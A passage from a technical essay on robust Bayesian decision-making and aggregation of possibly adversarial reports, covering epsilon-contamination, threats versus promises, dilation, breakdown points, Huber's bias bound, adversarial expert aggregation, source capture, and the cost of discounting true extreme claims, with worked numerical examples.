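- Mixing two acts with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, never changes which act the person prefers.
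- If a person is indifferent between two acts, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. Tossing a fair coin to choose a colour gives an even chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever it holds, so hedging has value.

For the contaminated class, the rule has a simple form. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, show that an act is worth

(1 − ε)E[u] + ε × min u

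where E[u] is its expected utility under the base prior and min u is the utility of its worst possible outcome. They describe someone who is 99% certain of a probability distribution and fears, with the other 1%, that she knows nothing at all.

Suppose a stranger tells the agent that it will lose N units unless it pays 1. The agent's base prior gives this claim negligible probability. Paying costs 1 for certain. Refusing has a worst outcome of −N, so at ε = 1% it is worth about −0.01N, and the agent pays once N exceeds 100. An agent that trusted a prior of one in a million would refuse until N reached a million.

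The agent in this calculation has received no evidence. The stranger only has to make it think of the loss, because the rule gives 1% of its weight to the worst outcome on the list, however improbable that outcome is under the base prior. Evidence makes the problem worse: if the agent updates every prior in the class after one alarm, the worst-case probability of the catastrophe is 98.9%, and the agent pays for any N above about 1.01. After the same alarm, an agent that trusts everything pays when N is above 112, and one that puts the 1% on its reports pays only when N is above about 11,300.

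Promises work much less well on this agent than threats do. If the stranger offers N units in return for 1, the worst case is that the agent pays and gets nothing, so the contamination adds no reason to pay. If the agent's prior that the stranger will deliver is one in a million, it accepts only when N exceeds about a million. The same claim can be ten thousand times more effective as a threat, so a liar who knows the agent's rule will use threats rather than promises.

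### Admitting the opposite scenario

The agent considered a world in which refusing causes the loss, but not one in which paying causes it. Suppose it considers both worlds, again with negligible base probability. The worst outcome of refusing is −N, and the worst outcome of paying is −1 − N. Refusing is then worth −0.01N and paying is worth −1 − 0.01N, so the agent refuses however large N is.

The opposite threats cancel here even if their probabilities aren't exactly equal, unlike under expected value, because the rule uses a separate worst case for each act, and the two worst cases differ only by the cost of paying. This leaves the ordinary expected value under the base prior π0, so the choice depends on π0 again. If π0 makes the stranger's version more probable than the opposite by one in a million, the agent pays once N passes about 1.01 million.

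The cancellation also requires the report to be equally probable under both scenarios. Suppose an alarm is 9,000 times more probable if refusing causes the loss than otherwise. After one alarm, the worst case for refusing has a probability of 98.9% and the worst case for paying about 1%, so the agent again pays for any N above 1.02. The opposite scenario therefore protects the agent against bare assertions, but not against a source the agent believes.

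### Losses without a limit

Nishimura and Ozaki prove their formula for acts with finitely many possible outcomes, so each act has a worst outcome. Gilboa and Schmeidler extend their theorem only to bounded acts, whose outcomes all lie between two fixed limits.

Without such limits, the rule fails. If the loss from refusing could be arbitrarily large, the value of refusing is below −0.01N for every N, which makes it minus infinity. If the loss from paying could also be arbitrarily large, both values are minus infinity and the rule cannot rank the two acts. An agent that uses ordinary expected value can avoid this problem if its prior falls fast enough as N grows, but here no base prior helps, because q can put all its weight on any loss. Neither a smaller ε nor requiring q to have a single peak helps, since a distribution spread evenly between 0 and −N has a single level peak and an average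 of −N/2. A floor on utility does let the rule rank the acts. If both acts can reach the floor, its contribution cancels and the choice depends only on the base prior.

Another possible solution comes from Huber, who, according to *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors*, recommended judging a posterior by a few quantiles, such as the median, instead of by averages, which depend on extreme tails. An agent that looked only at the median would ignore every improbable threat, including true ones. The paper plays down Huber's advice and finds that natural choices of utility function matter little for robustness, but it addresses outlying data, not unlimited stakes.

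### When learning widens the range

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, give a simple example of a stranger consequence of holding a set of priors. Someone flips a coin twice, and each flip has an even chance of heads. The agent knows nothing about how the flips are related, so it admits every joint distribution with these chances. The second flip might always match the first, always be the opposite of it, or anything in between.

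Before any flip, the probability that the second lands heads is exactly one half. Suppose the agent then sees the first land heads. The probability that the second lands heads is now 1 if it copies the first and 0 if it reverses the first, so the range is 0 to 1. Seeing tails gives the same range, so the agent knew in advance that looking would replace its precise probability with this range. Statisticians call this dilation, which happens when every possible result of an observation gives a wider range that contains the old one.

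Under the worst-case rule, dilation makes free information harmful. Suppose a $40 ticket pays $100 if the second flip lands heads. Before the first flip, the ticket has an expected profit of $10, so the agent buys it. After the first flip, whatever it shows, the worst-case chance of winning is zero, so the agent refuses the ticket. The agent would therefore have paid up to $10 not to see the first flip. An ordinary Bayesian never has this problem, because free information is always worth having before a decision, a result that Wasserman and Seidenfeld trace to Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good.

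An alarm raises both ends of the range and silence would have lowered both, so the wide range after one alarm is not dilation. But a fair coin can produce dilation. Suppose that after the alarm the agent tosses a coin and considers the statement "the coin landed heads if and only if the catastrophe is real". Before the agent looks, the statement's probability is exactly one half, whatever the chance of the catastrophe. If the agent sees heads, the statement is true exactly when the catastrophe is real, so its probability ranges from 0.9% to 98.9%. If it sees tails, the range is 1.1% to 99.1%. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that something like this can always happen when an agent has an imprecise probability and access to independent coins.

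They also show that dilation can occur for any ε above zero when the base distribution is continuous. The two drew different lessons from dilation, and Wasserman was among those who found it unacceptable to take a gamble that one would later reject whatever one observed. Constantinos Goutis, commenting on the paper, thought that dilation reveals uncertainty instead of creating it. In his view, the agent had always known almost nothing about how the two flips were related, and the precise probability of one half concealed this. Goutis seems right about the coins, but his reply doesn't settle whether the agent should buy the ticket.

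### A range or a single number?

The argument for reporting a range begins with the premise that the agent can't state an exact prior. The doctoral thesis *Robust Bayesian Analysis with Epsilon-Contaminated Classes (Unimodal)* holds that people can realistically state prior information only as a class of plausible priors. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes Berger's position that a statistical answer is good only if any reasonable model and prior would give about the same answer. By that standard, the agent can trust its conclusion after two alarms, when every prior in the class gives at least 98.8%, but not after one. If the agent reported only 0.9% after one alarm, a reader couldn't tell that the conclusion fails this standard.

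The main objection is that wide classes can make the range useless. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, notes that the class of all priors usually gives posterior ranges from 0 to 1, and that ranges around a base prior widen when the data conflict with it. A rare report of enormous stakes conflicts with the base prior in this way, so the range gives the agent the least guidance when it most needs help.

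More data need not help. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, proved that even when an agent's models match any finite number of features of the true distribution, its posterior range can remain as wide as possible after any number of observations made with finite precision. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, attribute this to the analysis picking the worst prior after seeing the data. An agent can gain robustness by restricting how improbable its models can make the data, but then it stops learning. As it relaxes the restriction, it learns again and its answers become brittle.

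The alarm case avoids this because the agent knows exactly how honest sources behave, so two alarms narrow the range. *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) argues that its stability proofs are compatible with brittleness, because posteriors may be stable only under very small changes to the prior. After one alarm, the highest posterior is still 48% when ε is 0.01%, and it drops to 9% only when ε is 0.001%.

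The shape of the class matters as well as its size. An alternative, the density ratio class, allows the odds between any two states to be wrong by at most a fixed factor. If that factor is 10, the range after one alarm is 0.09% to 8.3%, because the class cannot raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1%. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that, among the common neighbourhoods of a uniform distribution, only density ratio classes are immune to dilation. Pericchi warns that their limits can be very difficult to assess. An agent with no idea how far wrong its prior might be has no basis for choosing the factor.

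Pericchi also distinguishes two ways to read a set of priors. On one reading, each prior in the set is a belief that the agent could reasonably hold. On the other, only the set as a whole describes the agent's uncertainty, and the individual priors have no meaning on their own. On the first reading, the agent can narrow a wide range by dropping priors it doesn't find believable. The 98.9% after one alarm comes from a prior that gives the catastrophe a 1% chance before any alarm. If past records show that such catastrophes are much rarer, the agent can drop that prior, which lowers the top of the range.

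## How should several reports be combined when some may be adversarial?

An agent that doubts its own prior has to rely more on its reports, and if it has several, it can compare them. Suppose nine sources estimate how many lives a flood threatens, and they answer 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and one billion. The mean is about 111 million, and the median is 4. The truncated mean is the average after dropping the k lowest and k highest reports. With k = 1, the agent drops one of the 3s and the billion, and gets 31/7, or about 4.4.

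The mean gives each of the nine reports a weight of one ninth, so a single liar can move it to any value. The size of the lie hardly affects the median or the truncated mean. If the ninth report had been 7 instead of a billion, the median would still have been 4 and the truncated mean 4.4. If it had been 0, the median would still have been 4 and the truncated mean would have fallen to 4. In this example, one liar can therefore move the truncated mean by less than half a unit and can't move the median at all.

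Truncation doesn't require the agent to work out who is lying. It discards the highest and lowest reports, here the false billion and an honest 3. The lie still has a small effect, because the agent keeps an honest 6 that it would otherwise have dropped as the highest report.

### How many false reports a rule can withstand

The breakdown point is the share of adversarial reports at which an adversary can move a rule's answer anywhere. For a short list, Loh counts the most reports an adversary can rewrite with the answer still staying within some limit, then divides by the length of the list. For the nine reports, this gives 0 for the mean, 1/9 for the truncated mean with k = 1, and 4/9 for the median. If a second liar replaces the 6 with another billion, the truncated mean jumps to about 143 million and the median stays at 4. The median's breakdown point approaches one half as the list gets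 longer.

No rule can have a breakdown point above one half if it is translation-invariant, which means that adding the same amount to every report adds that amount to the answer. An adversary who rewrites half of a list can make it fit two honest lists that lie any distance apart, just as a shifted copy keeps ε below one half in Huber's model. The restriction to translation-invariant rules is needed because a rule that always answers 4 ignores the reports and so never breaks down.

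A rule that hasn't broken down may still be badly wrong. If four of the nine sources lie by reporting values above all the honest ones, the median becomes the highest honest report. Loh calls the breakdown point a very rough notion because it ignores how the honest reports are distributed. Huber compared it to the size of the disturbance that brings a bridge down. Loh reproduces a rule of thumb from a textbook by Hampel and co-authors that the influence function predicts the error well up to about a quarter of the breakdown point, which for the median is about 12% contamination.

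### The smallest possible worst-case bias

Huber's 1964 result that the median has the smallest worst-case bias among translation-invariant rules comes with a formula. Suppose honest reports follow a bell curve centred on the truth with a standard deviation of 1, and a share ε of the reports comes from an adversary. The adversary does the most harm by putting all its reports on one side, say far above the truth. The median b then has half of all reports below it, and all of those are honest, so

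(1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2

where Φ(b) is the share of the bell curve that lies below b. Solving for b gives

b = Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))).

At ε = 10%, the share of honest reports below the median is 1/1.8, or 55.6%, and b is about 0.14 standard deviations. b rises to 0.43 at ε = 25% and 0.97 at 40%, and it grows without limit as ε approaches one half.

Other rules can't beat this because the adversary can make two different truths produce the same distribution of reports. To the left of a point b, this distribution is the bell curve centred on 0, multiplied by 1 − ε. To the right of b, it is the bell curve centred on 2b, multiplied by the same factor. The value of b makes the total probability 1. If the truth is 0, the adversary can produce this distribution by adding reports to the right of b, where the second curve is higher than the first. If the truth is 2b, adding reports to the left of b produces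 the same distribution.

With ε at 10%, the true value could be 0 or 0.28, and any rule has to give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 0.14 in one of them. The median is 0.14, halfway between the two values.

More data does not remove this bias, because even unlimited reports would only reveal their distribution, which is consistent with both possible true values. With a worst-case adversary at ε = 10%, increasing the number of reports from 100 to 10,000 reduces the median's chance error from about 0.14 to 0.014, but its bias stays at 0.14.

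Protection also costs precision when nobody lies. The table compares the rules for bell-curve data.

| Rule | Breakdown point | Extra reports needed if all are honest | Worst-case bias at ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | none | unlimited |
| Truncated mean, dropping 20% at each end | 20% | 14% | 0.16 |
| Median | 50% | 57% | 0.14 |

Martin and Zamar (1993), in *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location*, consider the median too inefficient for some uses. According to Fraiman and colleagues, Martin and Zamar looked for the rule with the least variance on clean data among those whose worst-case bias stays below a chosen limit. The truncated mean in the table is a simple compromise of this kind. It protects against bias only slightly less well than the median and needs a quarter as many extra reports as the median does.

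The agent should drop a share of reports larger than ε, because the number of false reports varies by chance in Huber's model. Out of 100 reports at ε = 10%, more than ten will be false about 42% of the time, but more than twenty less than 0.1% of the time.

### When honest reports are sometimes extreme

These figures assume that honest reports follow a bell curve. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Error bounds of Median-of-means estimators with VC-dimension*, assume only that honest reports have a finite variance. Their error bound has two terms that shrink as reports accumulate and a third, proportional to √ε, that does not. At ε = 1%, √ε is 0.1, whereas the median's worst-case bias under a bell curve is 0.013.

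The larger term comes from honest reports that look like lies. In a distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about 1% of reports can be ten standard deviations above the rest, which raises the mean by about 0.1. An agent that allows for 1% contamination can't tell whether such reports are honest and should be included in the average, or are lies and should be left out. Reports about stakes could realistically follow such a distribution, because most floods do little damage and a few do a great deal.

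Wang and colleagues study median-of-means, in which the agent divides the reports at random into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages. For example, it might split the nine flood reports into (3, 4, 5), (3, 4, 6) and (4, 5, one billion). The averages are 4, 4.3 and about 333 million, and their median is 4.3. Each liar can spoil only one block, so the method needs more than twice as many blocks as there are liars. Averaging within blocks lets moderately extreme honest reports count, unlike in a plain median.

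### Experts who know the truth and collude

Competitions often combine judges' scores with a truncated mean. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, ask whether this is the best available rule. They begin with an example of five judges, some of whom may have been bribed to raise or lower a score.

In one model, the truth is either state 1, such as rain, or state 0, such as no rain, and each of n experts reports "high" or "low". Truthful experts report the signal they received. They all have the same probability of saying "high" when the state is 1, and a lower probability when it is 0. The other k experts are adversaries, who know the true state and every truthful report, and can coordinate. The rule-maker, who decides how to combine the reports, sees only how many experts said "high". The rule-maker doesn't know how the truthful experts' errors are related,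 so they might err independently or in large groups.

Guo and Kong judge a rule by its regret, which is its expected loss minus that of an ideal forecaster who sees only the truthful reports and knows how their errors are related. Regret is more useful here than loss because every rule does badly when the experts know nothing. The best rule has the smallest regret under the worst combination of error patterns and adversarial strategy.

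If the loss is the absolute distance between the forecast and the truth, and the share of adversaries is not too large, the truncated mean is optimal. It drops the k highest and k lowest of the n reports and averages the rest. When x experts say "high", the forecast is 0 if x is k or less, 1 if x is n − k or more, and (x − k)/(n − 2k) in between.

The proof constructs a worst case. Suppose there are ten experts, two of them adversaries, both states are equally likely, and each truthful expert is right 80% of the time. In state 1, with probability 73%, all eight truthful experts say "high"; otherwise only two do. Either way, both adversaries say "low". In state 0, with probability 73%, none of the truthful experts say "high"; otherwise six do. Either way, both adversaries say "high".

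In either state, the rule-maker therefore sees either eight or two "high" reports. Its best option is to follow the majority, which is wrong 27% of the time. The ideal forecaster is never wrong, because eight or two truthful "high" reports always mean state 1, and six or none always mean state 0. No rule can have a regret below 0.27 in this case, and Guo and Kong show that the truncated mean's regret never exceeds 0.27 in any other case.

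Their formula for the regret simplifies to

e × (1 − γ) / (1 − 2γ)

where γ is the share of experts who are adversaries and e is the probability that a single truthful expert is wrong. In the example e is 20%, so the regret is 0.2 with no adversaries, 0.225 when they are 10% of the experts, 0.27 at 20% and 0.35 at 30%. Only the share appears in the formula, so two adversaries among ten experts do as much harm as 200 among 1,000. More experts don't help because the truthful ones may err in groups, and the rule-maker has to guard against that.

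The regret reaches 0.5 when 37.5% of the experts are adversaries. Always giving the same forecast would do just as well, and beyond this point the best rule ignores the reports. Huber's model gives the same limit for a single report from one of these truthful experts, whose chances of saying "high" in the two states differ by 0.6. So in this worst case, consulting more experts doesn't raise the limit on contamination.

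The rule-maker has to choose k and may get it wrong. Guo and Kong state that the regret grows roughly in proportion to the miscount. (Their printed formula for this appears to have a sign reversed, so the following figures come directly from their model.) With two adversaries among the ten experts, dropping two reports from each end gives a regret of 0.27. Dropping one from each end gives 0.325 and dropping three gives 0.32, so a miscount of one in either direction is still better than a plain average, which gives 0.36.

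### Avoiding certainty

Squared loss penalises confident errors more heavily than absolute loss, and the best rule for it is more cautious. Guo and Kong show that this rule is also flat up to k "high" reports, rises in a straight line, and is flat again from n − k. But its forecasts never reach 0 or 1. In the example, it forecasts 27% when two or fewer experts say "high", 50% when five do, and 73% when eight or more do. The 27% and 73% are the probabilities of state 1 in the worst case described above.

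This rule needs more information than the truncated mean does, because the rule-maker must know the prior probability of each state and how accurate the truthful experts are. Guo and Kong prove that a rule-maker who knows neither can do no better than always forecasting 50%, with or without adversaries. A rule-maker who knows only the prior should always forecast the prior.

They also tested the rules on image classification with 100 models, each trained on a random 20,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each model reported whether an image belonged to one chosen class, such as cats. The researchers added adversaries that either always contradicted the majority of the truthful models or answered at random.

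Against contradicting adversaries, the piecewise linear rule had lower squared-loss regret than averaging and majority voting, although majority voting came close. Averaging got much worse as adversaries were added, but it beat the piecewise linear rule when there were only a few random adversaries. When the rules had to give a definite answer, majority voting and a randomised version of truncation were both right about 96% of the time, compared with about 98% for a single model trained on all the data.

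The test is mild because the individual models were right about 85% to 90% of the time and usually agreed, so a minority of adversarial reports could seldom change the majority answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the correlated errors that make the worst case bad.

### When only one expert knows

In Guo and Kong's main model, experts can report only "high" or "low", so none can make a stronger claim than another. Their results are much worse when experts can report probabilities and some may know far more than others.

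Suppose one expert knows which of two states is true, and the other honest experts know only that both are equally likely. A single adversary can then make the reports useless by saying 0% when the informed expert says 100%, and 100% when the informed expert says 0%. Everyone else says 50%, so the rule-maker sees the same list either way and can do no better than forecast 50%, however many honest but uninformed experts it consults. With m possible states, m − 1 adversaries are enough. The truncated mean also gives 50% here, because it drops the informed expert's report along with the adversary's. Any rule that guards against a single adversary has this difficulty when only one honest expert is informed.

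Guo and Kong's general measure of the danger from adversaries is how far the ideal forecaster's answer could move if k of the reports were different. For squared loss, the regret is at most the square of that distance and at least that square times a quarter of the probability of the least likely set of reports. An agent is therefore most vulnerable when a few sources provide most of the information.

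### When one adversary controls every source

The rules above assume a limit on the share of reports that are false. One adversary may exceed that limit by controlling every source, for example by breaking into a network they all use or by inventing the sources. Suppose this happens with probability ε, and that otherwise every source is honest and independent. When it happens, the median and the truncated mean offer no protection, because the adversary chooses all nine flood reports.

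The ceiling on a single report's evidence now applies to the whole set. Let q be the probability that honest sources would send a particular set of reports if the claim were true. The agent can count on that set appearing with probability at least (1 − ε)q when the claim is true, because the adversary may send something else. When the claim is false, an adversary who controls everything can imitate honest sources that have seen a real catastrophe, so the set can appear with probability at least εq. The ratio that the agent can rely on is therefore at most

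(1 − ε)q / εq = (1 − ε)/ε.

At ε = 1%, this is 99, so even a thousand agreeing alarms can't raise the probability of the catastrophe from one in a million to more than about 0.01%. Under the earlier assumption that each source has a separate 1% chance of capture, four alarms were enough to raise it to about 98%.

Agreement among sources can bring a claim to even odds only if the claim's prior probability is at least the probability of joint capture. In the alarm case, the agent would have to be sure to about one part in a million that nobody controls all the sources. That is hard to establish by counting sources, and investigating what they have in common may be more useful than another alarm. Suppose the agent puts the chance of joint capture at one in 10,000 and also allows a separate 1% chance of capture for each source. Two alarms that it treats as separate would multiply the odds by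 about 7,800, while the possibility of joint capture limits the multiplier to 9,999. A third alarm brings the agent close to that limit, and a fourth adds almost nothing.

Perfect agreement can also be a warning sign. An honest source misses one catastrophe in ten, so a real catastrophe would produce about 900 alarms from a thousand honest sources. The chance that all thousand would raise the alarm is about one in 10⁴⁶. A careful adversary would avoid this pattern by keeping some sources silent.

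Honest sources can be dependent too. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times more likely to be positive in people who have it. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%, and three independent positive results would raise it to about 50%. But if the second and third tests tend to give a false positive whenever the first does, a patient who treats them as independent will be far too confident of having the disease. If they always repeat the first result, the probability stays at about 1%. Neyman notes that in practice there may be no data on how the tests are related.

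### Asking the sources further questions

An agent can find out how its sources are related by asking them. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, study the case where the agent can ask experts to predict one another's answers as well as the quantity itself.

In Frongillo and colleagues' main example, each expert sees one private signal and one signal that all of them share. The signals are independent and have mean zero, and the agent wants to estimate their sum. Suppose the shared signal is 5 and three experts' private signals are 1, −2 and 3. The experts forecast 6, 3 and 8. These add up to 17, while the true sum is 7, because the forecasts count the shared signal three times. The agent can't correct this from the forecasts alone, since it doesn't know how much they overlap. The researchers cite a proof that, with many experts,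 no way of combining such forecasts guarantees a meaningful improvement over guessing zero.

The agent can solve the problem by asking one more question: what does the first expert think the second will say? The first expert knows the shared signal and expects the second's private signal to be zero, so the first expert predicts 5. The agent subtracts 5 from each forecast to recover the private signals 1, −2 and 3, then sums them and adds the shared 5 once to get 7.

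Frongillo and colleagues extend this to experts whose information overlaps in any pattern, as long as the quantity is a sum of independent signals. With n experts, n questions are enough to recover everything the experts know. The first expert gives a forecast, and each later expert says what their own information adds to what the earlier experts knew. If the agent can ask only d questions, the best strategy leaves a share 1 − d/n of the variation in the answer unexplained in the worst case, which is 60% for four questions and ten experts.

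Some of these questions require long chains of reasoning, such as what one expert expects a second to think a third will say. If the agent uses linear rules and can ask any number of questions but limits the length of the chains, the error becomes small only when the chains are long compared with √n, where n is the number of experts. For 100 experts, √n is 10, and few people could reason reliably through that many layers.

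This model uses payments to make experts honest. An expert who predicts a quantity earns 1 minus the square of the error, so reporting their honest expectation earns the most on average. An expert who predicts a colleague's report earns more the closer the prediction is to that report. If every expert wants to maximise expected payment, and all of them know the same prior distribution of signals, honest answers are the only equilibrium. But a small payment won't change the motives of an adversary who wants the agent to hand over money or evacuate a city. The payments also depend on eventually learning the true quantity, and an agent that acts to prevent a catastrophe may never learn it.

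A lie can do more damage in this scheme than in a plain average. In the example, the answer is the sum of the forecasts minus n − 1 times the first expert's prediction. If that expert says 4 instead of 5, the answer rises from 7 to 9. With 100 experts, the same lie would shift it by 99. Because all the honest answers to the extra question agree here, the agent could ask everyone and take the median, but a liar's own forecast would still enter the sum at full weight. If one adversary controls every source, the adversary also answers the further questions.

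## What does the protection cost when the extreme claim is true?

Huber introduced the cap with the caveat that the "discordant minority" might be a prime source of information. Clipping, truncation and the cap all limit a minority's influence, whether it is lying or right. When the minority is right, the size of the agent's loss depends on what the agent wanted the reports for.

### Precision when nobody lies

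Clipping loses some precision even if every source is honest. Statisticians measure the loss by efficiency, which is the variance of the plain mean divided by the variance of the clipped estimate when the reports follow a bell curve. At 95% efficiency, the clipped estimate needs 100 reports to be as precise as the mean of 95.

For Huber's rule with clipping point c, the efficiency is

(share of reports within c of the centre)² / (average squared distance after clipping)

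with distances in standard deviations. At c = 1, 68.3% of honest reports lie within the clipping point and the average squared distance after clipping is 0.516, so the efficiency is 0.683²/0.516, or about 90%.

| Clipping point c | Honest reports clipped | Efficiency | Extra reports needed | Worst-case bias at ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 99% | 1% | 0.23 |
| 1.345 | 18% | 95% | 5% | 0.18 |
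| 1 | 32% | 90% | 11% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 79% | 26% | 0.15 |
| 0 (the median) | all | 64% | 57% | 0.14 |

Martin and Zamar found that an agent can raise the efficiency of its estimate from the median's 64% to 90–95% with a relatively small increase in worst-case bias. They also found that the most efficient M-estimator for a given limit on bias is almost identical to Huber's.

The protection improves accuracy instead of reducing it if honest sources sometimes make large mistakes. If 1% of honest reports have errors ten times the usual size, the variance of a single report rises from 1 to 1.99, and the variance of the mean rises by the same factor. Huber's rule with c = 1.345 has a variance of about 1.09 per report, so the mean needs about 83% more reports to match it.

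### Ignoring a true alarm

The loss is larger when the agent has to act on a rare claim. In the alarm case, suppose responding prevents the catastrophe at a loss of 1 unit, while ignoring a real catastrophe leads to a loss of 1,000 units. On average, a million reports will include one real catastrophe.

An agent without the cap gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.9% after an alarm. The expected loss from ignoring the alarm is about 8.9, so the agent responds every time. If the channel is clean, it responds about 101 times in a million reports, and about 100 of those are honest mistakes. It also catches the real catastrophe nine times in ten, which is worth 900, for a net gain of about 799 over never responding.

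Suppose an adversary controls 1% of the reports, raises the alarm whenever nothing is wrong and stays silent when the catastrophe is real. The same agent then responds about 10,100 times, catches the catastrophe 89% of the time and loses about 9,209.

The capped agent, which assumes 1% contamination, gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.009% after an alarm. Its expected loss from ignoring the alarm is about 0.09, so it never responds, and its result is 0 in both cases.

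Let q be the probability that the channel is contaminated. The cap is worthwhile if the expected loss it avoids, 9,209q, exceeds the expected gain it gives up, 799(1 − q), which happens when q is above about 8%. An agent that is 95% sure its channel is clean would therefore do better without the cap. The 8% threshold assumes the worst adversary, and it would rise to about 16% if the adversary raised false alarms only half as often.

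The balance depends on the stake, because the uncapped agent responds when the stake is above 112 and the capped agent only when it is above about 11,300. The table shows the uncapped agent's result over a million reports at stakes between these thresholds, where the capped agent's result is always 0.

| Stake | Clean channel | 1% contamination | Break-even chance of contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
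| 200 | +79 | −9,922 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | +799 | −9,209 | 8% |
| 5,000 | +4,399 | −5,645 | 44% |
| 10,000 | +8,899 | −1,190 | 88% |

The loss from false alarms is about the same at every stake, while the value of catching a real catastrophe grows with the stake. The agent therefore gives up more by using the cap when the alarms are about larger losses. At a stake of 10,000, it should use the cap only if it is nearly sure that someone is exploiting the channel.

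Above 11,300, both agents respond and the cap causes no loss, because the prior in this example stays at one in a million whatever the stake. An agent that also applies the leverage penalty ignores a single alarm however large the stake, so its loss when the alarm is true has no limit.

These averages don't show who bears the loss. When the catastrophe happens, the uncapped agent loses about 101 on average, usually 1 but occasionally 1,000. The capped agent always loses 1,000. Its result of 0 only measures the difference from never responding.

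A check that uses few resources can remove most of this loss. Suppose the agent can find out for certain whether an alarm is true before it responds. At a stake of 1,000, this check is worth up to about 0.09 units even to the capped agent. If the check uses 0.05 units, an agent that checks every alarm and responds only to true ones gains about 894 in a clean channel and about 385 in a contaminated one. It does better than both the capped and uncapped agents in each channel.

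A second independent source helps almost as much. With that source and a stake of 1,000, both agents respond only when both sources raise the alarm. This policy gains about 809 if both channels are clean and about 691 if each has a separate 1% contamination. The gain disappears if one adversary may control both sources.

### When a true rare event looks like contamination

An agent may instead want to know an average, such as the mean loss from a flood. Heavy-tailed honest reports then cause the same difficulty as before, because the agent cannot distinguish a true event of probability ε from contamination of size ε. Suppose 99% of reports put the loss at 0, meaning an ordinary flood, and 1% put it at 10. The true average is 0 if an adversary invented the large losses and 0.1 if they are real, so any rule is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases.

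*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) bases the general form of this argument on a limit that Rubio and Víšek gave for tests. The agent can't tell apart two honest distributions within a total variation distance of ε/(1 − ε), so it must accept an error comparable to the largest difference between the true answers for any two such distributions.

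How big that is depends on how extreme an honest report can be. If there is no limit, the error has none either. Suppose the agent knows that the average of |x|^(1+α) over honest reports x is at most 1. Taking α = 1 limits the variance, and a smaller α allows heavier tails. An event with probability ε and size x adds ε × x^(1+α) to that average, so x can be at most ε^(−1/(1+α)). Multiplying by ε gives the most that the event can add to the true mean:

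ε × ε^(−1/(1+α)) = ε^(α/(1+α))

| Tail limit | Largest event at ε = 1% | Effect on the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1 (finite variance) | 10 | 0.10 |
| α = 0.5 | 22 | 0.22 |
| α = 0.1 | 66 | 0.66 |

The unavoidable error is at least half the value in the last column. The error can be far smaller when honest reports follow a bell curve, an assumption that rules out a true event of this kind.

*Robust mean estimation under star-shaped constraints with heavy-tailed noise* (2026) proves separate lower bounds for the error from having few reports and the error from contamination. It treats symmetric distributions separately. The flood argument would not work for them, because a real cluster of large losses would need a matching cluster of large gains.

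Having too few reports affects the tail in much the same way as contamination. *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) proves that with n honest reports the error can't shrink faster than about (1/n)^(α/(1+α)), the same exponent as in the contamination bound, with 1/n in place of ε. The reason is similar, since an event with a probability well below 1/n probably won't appear in n reports. An agent that allows for 1% contamination therefore learns roughly as much about rare events from millions of reports as it would from a hundred honest ones.

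The same numbers show how much an agent ignores by dropping the highest 1% of reports. If losses follow a power law in which the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x^(1+α), the worst fraction ε of cases accounts for ε^(α/(1+α)) of the total. For the worst 1%, that is 10% at α = 1 and 66% at α = 0.1. In the prior that Kaas proposed for charities, where α is 0.5, the best 1% of charities save 22% of the lives. Dropping extreme reports is harmless only when extremes contribute little to the total, and for disasters and charities they may contribute most of it.

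Whether to drop extreme claims depends partly on what the agent expects after it decides. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two approaches. Robust statistics assumes that contamination entered the data before the decision and will be absent when the decision takes effect, so the analyst can be optimistic and try to recover the clean data. Distributionally robust optimisation assumes that the world may change for the worse after the decision, so the analyst plans for the worst distribution close to the data.

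In the flood example, an analyst who removes the top 1% of reports plans for an average loss of 0. An analyst who instead moves an extra 1% of probability to the worst outcome plans for about 0.2. If the large floods are real, the true average is 0.1, so the first analyst builds no defences and the second builds too many.

### The Clemente problem

Another protection is to pull every extreme figure towards the group average. This guards against luck more than lies, but it has the same weakness, which Efron's *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (2010) names after the baseball player Roberto Clemente.

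A batting average is the share of a player's attempts that produce a hit. Early in the 1970 season, the statistician Carl Morris collected the averages of 18 players who had each batted 45 times. He wanted to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. Clemente had 18 hits, an average of .400, and the group average was .265.

The James–Stein method moves every player's average the same proportion of the way towards the group average, and it estimates that proportion from the data. Here it removed about four fifths of each player's distance from the group average of .265. It lowered Clemente's prediction to .294 and raised Thurman Munson's from .178 to .247. The total squared error was less than a third of the error from using each player's own average. An improvement was expected, because with four or more cases the method always has a lower expected total error than the raw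 averages, if the errors follow a bell curve.

But a method with a low total error can still predict badly for unusual individuals. Clemente hit .346 over the rest of the season, so the method underrated him by .052. Fans already knew that he was exceptional, and in Efron's words he was "learning too much from the experience of others". His raw average of .400 was no better, since it overrated him by .054.

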